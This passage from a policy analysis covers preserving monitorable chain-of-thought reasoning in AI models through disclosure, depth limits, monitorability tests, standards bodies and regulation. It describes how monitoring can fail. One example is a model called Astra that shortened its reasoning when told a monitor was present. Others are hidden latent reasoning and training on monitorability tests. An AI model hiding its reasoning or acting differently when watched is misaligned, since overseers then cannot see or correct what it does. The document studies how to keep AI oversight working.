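*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four measures for developers to publish: how natural the reasoning looks, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the chain of thought helps those monitors. Its audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left something out. But each measure had already been reported by at least one developer, so publishing all four seems feasible.

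Disclosure makes it easier to detect when a developer switches away from readable reasoning, but it does not add a penalty for switching. It helps most when developers are willing to keep readable reasoning as long as they can see that their rivals are keeping it too.

### What companies and governments have adopted

No binding limit on latent reasoning appears to be in force. The nearest thing is OpenAI's promise not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo noted that the company left the limit undefined, which gives rivals little reason to hold back. A November study by Pachocki and a team at OpenAI measured two proxies for monitorability that could be used to set a limit, but its summary gives no threshold for either.

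80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. This kind of condition protects a careful company from being undercut, but it means one careless competitor can release every company that made a similar promise.

Companies have done more to allow outside scrutiny. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had this access, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. These evaluators could check whether the companies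 kept to a depth limit, if they adopted one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working on a standards body modelled on the US financial industry's self-regulator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea and wanted the body to test advanced models before release. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI was discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organisations. Such a body would be well suited to setting a limit on depth or monitorability.

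*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes talks on a binding agreement to let the two companies test each other's commercial models. The tests would probably reveal little about monitorability, because each company would access the other's models through the same kind of interface customers use. The Stack reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra through such an interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated hacking exercises.

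In the United States, the main legislative proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, describe as a bipartisan bill that would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a critical commentary, large developers would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and undergo yearly audits. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the plan was good enough, including for models used only inside the company. That assessment could cover hidden reasoning, but only if the assessors treated it as part of catastrophic risk. In December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, still described mandatory testing before release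 as an idea under discussion.

European law does not clearly require readable reasoning either. The Stack suggests that Astra might conflict with the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation or its logging rules for high-risk systems. As described there, neither rule requires a model to write out its reasoning, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, which is weaker than a duty to preserve it.

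### Checking a closed model

Outsiders cannot calculate the depth of a model whose design is secret. Redwood Research suggests that a third party could verify a company's depth figure without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. The company could publish the figure as a multiple of a well-known open model's depth, which would reveal less about its own design.

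Secrets of this kind are hard to keep, as the leak about Astra's loops showed, but leaks can leave details unclear. After that one, people still disagreed about how many loops OpenAI used. Repeated reviews would also make detection more likely. If each six-monthly review had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, four reviews over two years would have a 76% chance of exposing it.

Evaluators could also look for the effects of a deeper design. If a new method improves a model's scores on tests taken without written reasoning much more than its overall scores, the model is probably doing more of its thinking internally. Evaluators would need the company's help, since OpenAI does not plan to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off.

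A looped model creates a further problem because the company may be able to raise the number of loops after the check. The check would have to cover the largest number of loops the company uses anywhere, and ideally the largest number at which the model still works well.

### Antitrust and developers outside the agreement

If rival companies agree not to use a cheaper design, a court might treat this as an agreement to keep costs and prices high. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, while Amodei wants the government to help companies coordinate.

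The legal risk depends on the form of the rule. Redwood's proposal leaves every company free to choose its own architecture, so it should raise fewer antitrust problems than a joint ban. If a law set the limit, companies would not need to agree among themselves. A standards body falls somewhere in between, and the companies that build the models would help write the rules for their competitors.

Some developers may stay out of any agreement. Scripps News reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the standards body. Nobody from a Chinese developer co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability, and Amodei has acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to get. He thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to agree on, and shared testing of models before release would be harder. A limit on architecture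 would probably be at least as hard as shared testing, because inspectors would need to learn how each model works.

An agreement can survive without everyone joining if the outsiders are far enough behind. Suppose an outsider trails by four months. To catch up, it would need a design about 2.2 times as efficient if effective compute grows tenfold a year (10^(1/3) ≈ 2.15), or about 3.7 times as efficient if it grows 50-fold. A 10% efficiency gain would not threaten the members, but the tenfold gain in Delaney's informal survey would let the outsider overtake them.

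### Limiting depth or limiting lost monitorability

A ban on looped transformers would be easy to write but also to avoid. It would forbid running a 32-layer model twice but allow a 64-layer model, which has the same depth. It would also allow a full-bandwidth transformer, which passes its hidden state forward along with each token and can do far more hidden reasoning than a model that loops a few times.

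A limit on opaque serial depth avoids this problem because it applies to any design. Redwood Research finds that no open model with written reasoning exceeds a depth of 17,000, and expects that few if any closed models exceed twice that. By Redwood's approximation, each layer of a large model adds about 86 to the depth. If the limit were 50,000, the looped model described earlier, which ran 200 layers in sequence, would pass with a depth of about 17,000. With 40 loops instead of four, it would run 1,640 layers and fail with a depth of about 141,000. The earlier example of long latent reasoning would also fail, at about 86 million. That is so far above current models that the exact limit matters less than having one. Irving's objection would still apply, though, since a model might do something dangerous at a depth well below 50,000.

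The alternative is to limit the loss of monitorability itself.

| | Limit on depth | Limit on measured monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows the result | Before training | After at least some training |
| What it can miss | Unreadable text, more capable forward passes, some hidden messages between agents | Misbehaviour that the tests don't cover |
| Likely way around it | A design that exploits a gap in the definition | Training the model to do well on the tests |
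| Result for Astra | Probably a pass | A fail, if the limit were GPT-5.6 Sol's level |

The last row shows why a depth limit is not enough. Astra's monitorability fell substantially even though, by Pachocki's figure, its depth is modest. A strict monitorability limit would have caught this drop, but it would also have blocked Astra after OpenAI had paid to train it, even though Astra behaved better than its predecessor on most of the company's alignment tests.

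Developers would need a common test for such a limit. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data and its scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The score multiplies the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of innocent behaviour that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, while one that flags everything scores 0. Public tests let outsiders compare models, but developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident.

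A model's behaviour may also change when it is told about a monitor. Gizmodo reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. Redwood Research therefore recommends stress tests in which researchers try to make the model evade monitoring, first with a simple instruction, then with a carefully improved one, then with extra training.

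Redwood's proposed policy combines the two kinds of limit. A company would use depth to identify risky architectures before training and specify in advance which test results could show that a deeper design had not made its models harder to monitor. This would give developers a warning while they can still change the design cheaply, without banning every deep model.

### Freezing progress or protecting a failing method

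A fixed limit could block better options. Korbak and colleagues warn that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form might rule out more effective safety methods, such as some kinds of process supervision. A latent design might also turn out to be easy to decode. The Frontier Model Forum deals with this by keeping its preference only until other methods provide similar insight. A binding limit could include the same exception if outside experts, not just the developer that wants to switch, judge whether the new method is good enough.

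In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that most policy interventions involve complex trade-offs, but that developing measures of monitorability and using them in decisions seems to have no significant downside. This supports disclosure now but doesn't settle whether a hard limit is justified.

Another objection is that the chain of thought will stop being useful whatever developers agree to. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, called it too fragile to coordinate around and predicted that strategies based on it would eventually fail. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK institute AISI in December 2026, offers some support for this, reporting that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Better pretraining lets models do more without writing anything down, and a depth limit would not prevent that.

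Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, replied to Achiam that developers should not break a useful method early just because it will break eventually, especially when they have no long-term replacement. The method has already helped in at least one serious case. According to Gizmodo, Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, wrote that losing the chain of thought "would have greatly undermined our investigation". A few more years of readable reasoning could help investigators understand other incidents while researchers look for alternatives.

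An agreement could do harm if companies treated compliance as proof of safety. A short piece of bad reasoning can stay hidden even in a model that meets a depth limit, so developers would need to keep monitoring models' actions and working on other methods. Delaney and colleagues also want outside researchers to develop ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case the effort to preserve existing ones fails.
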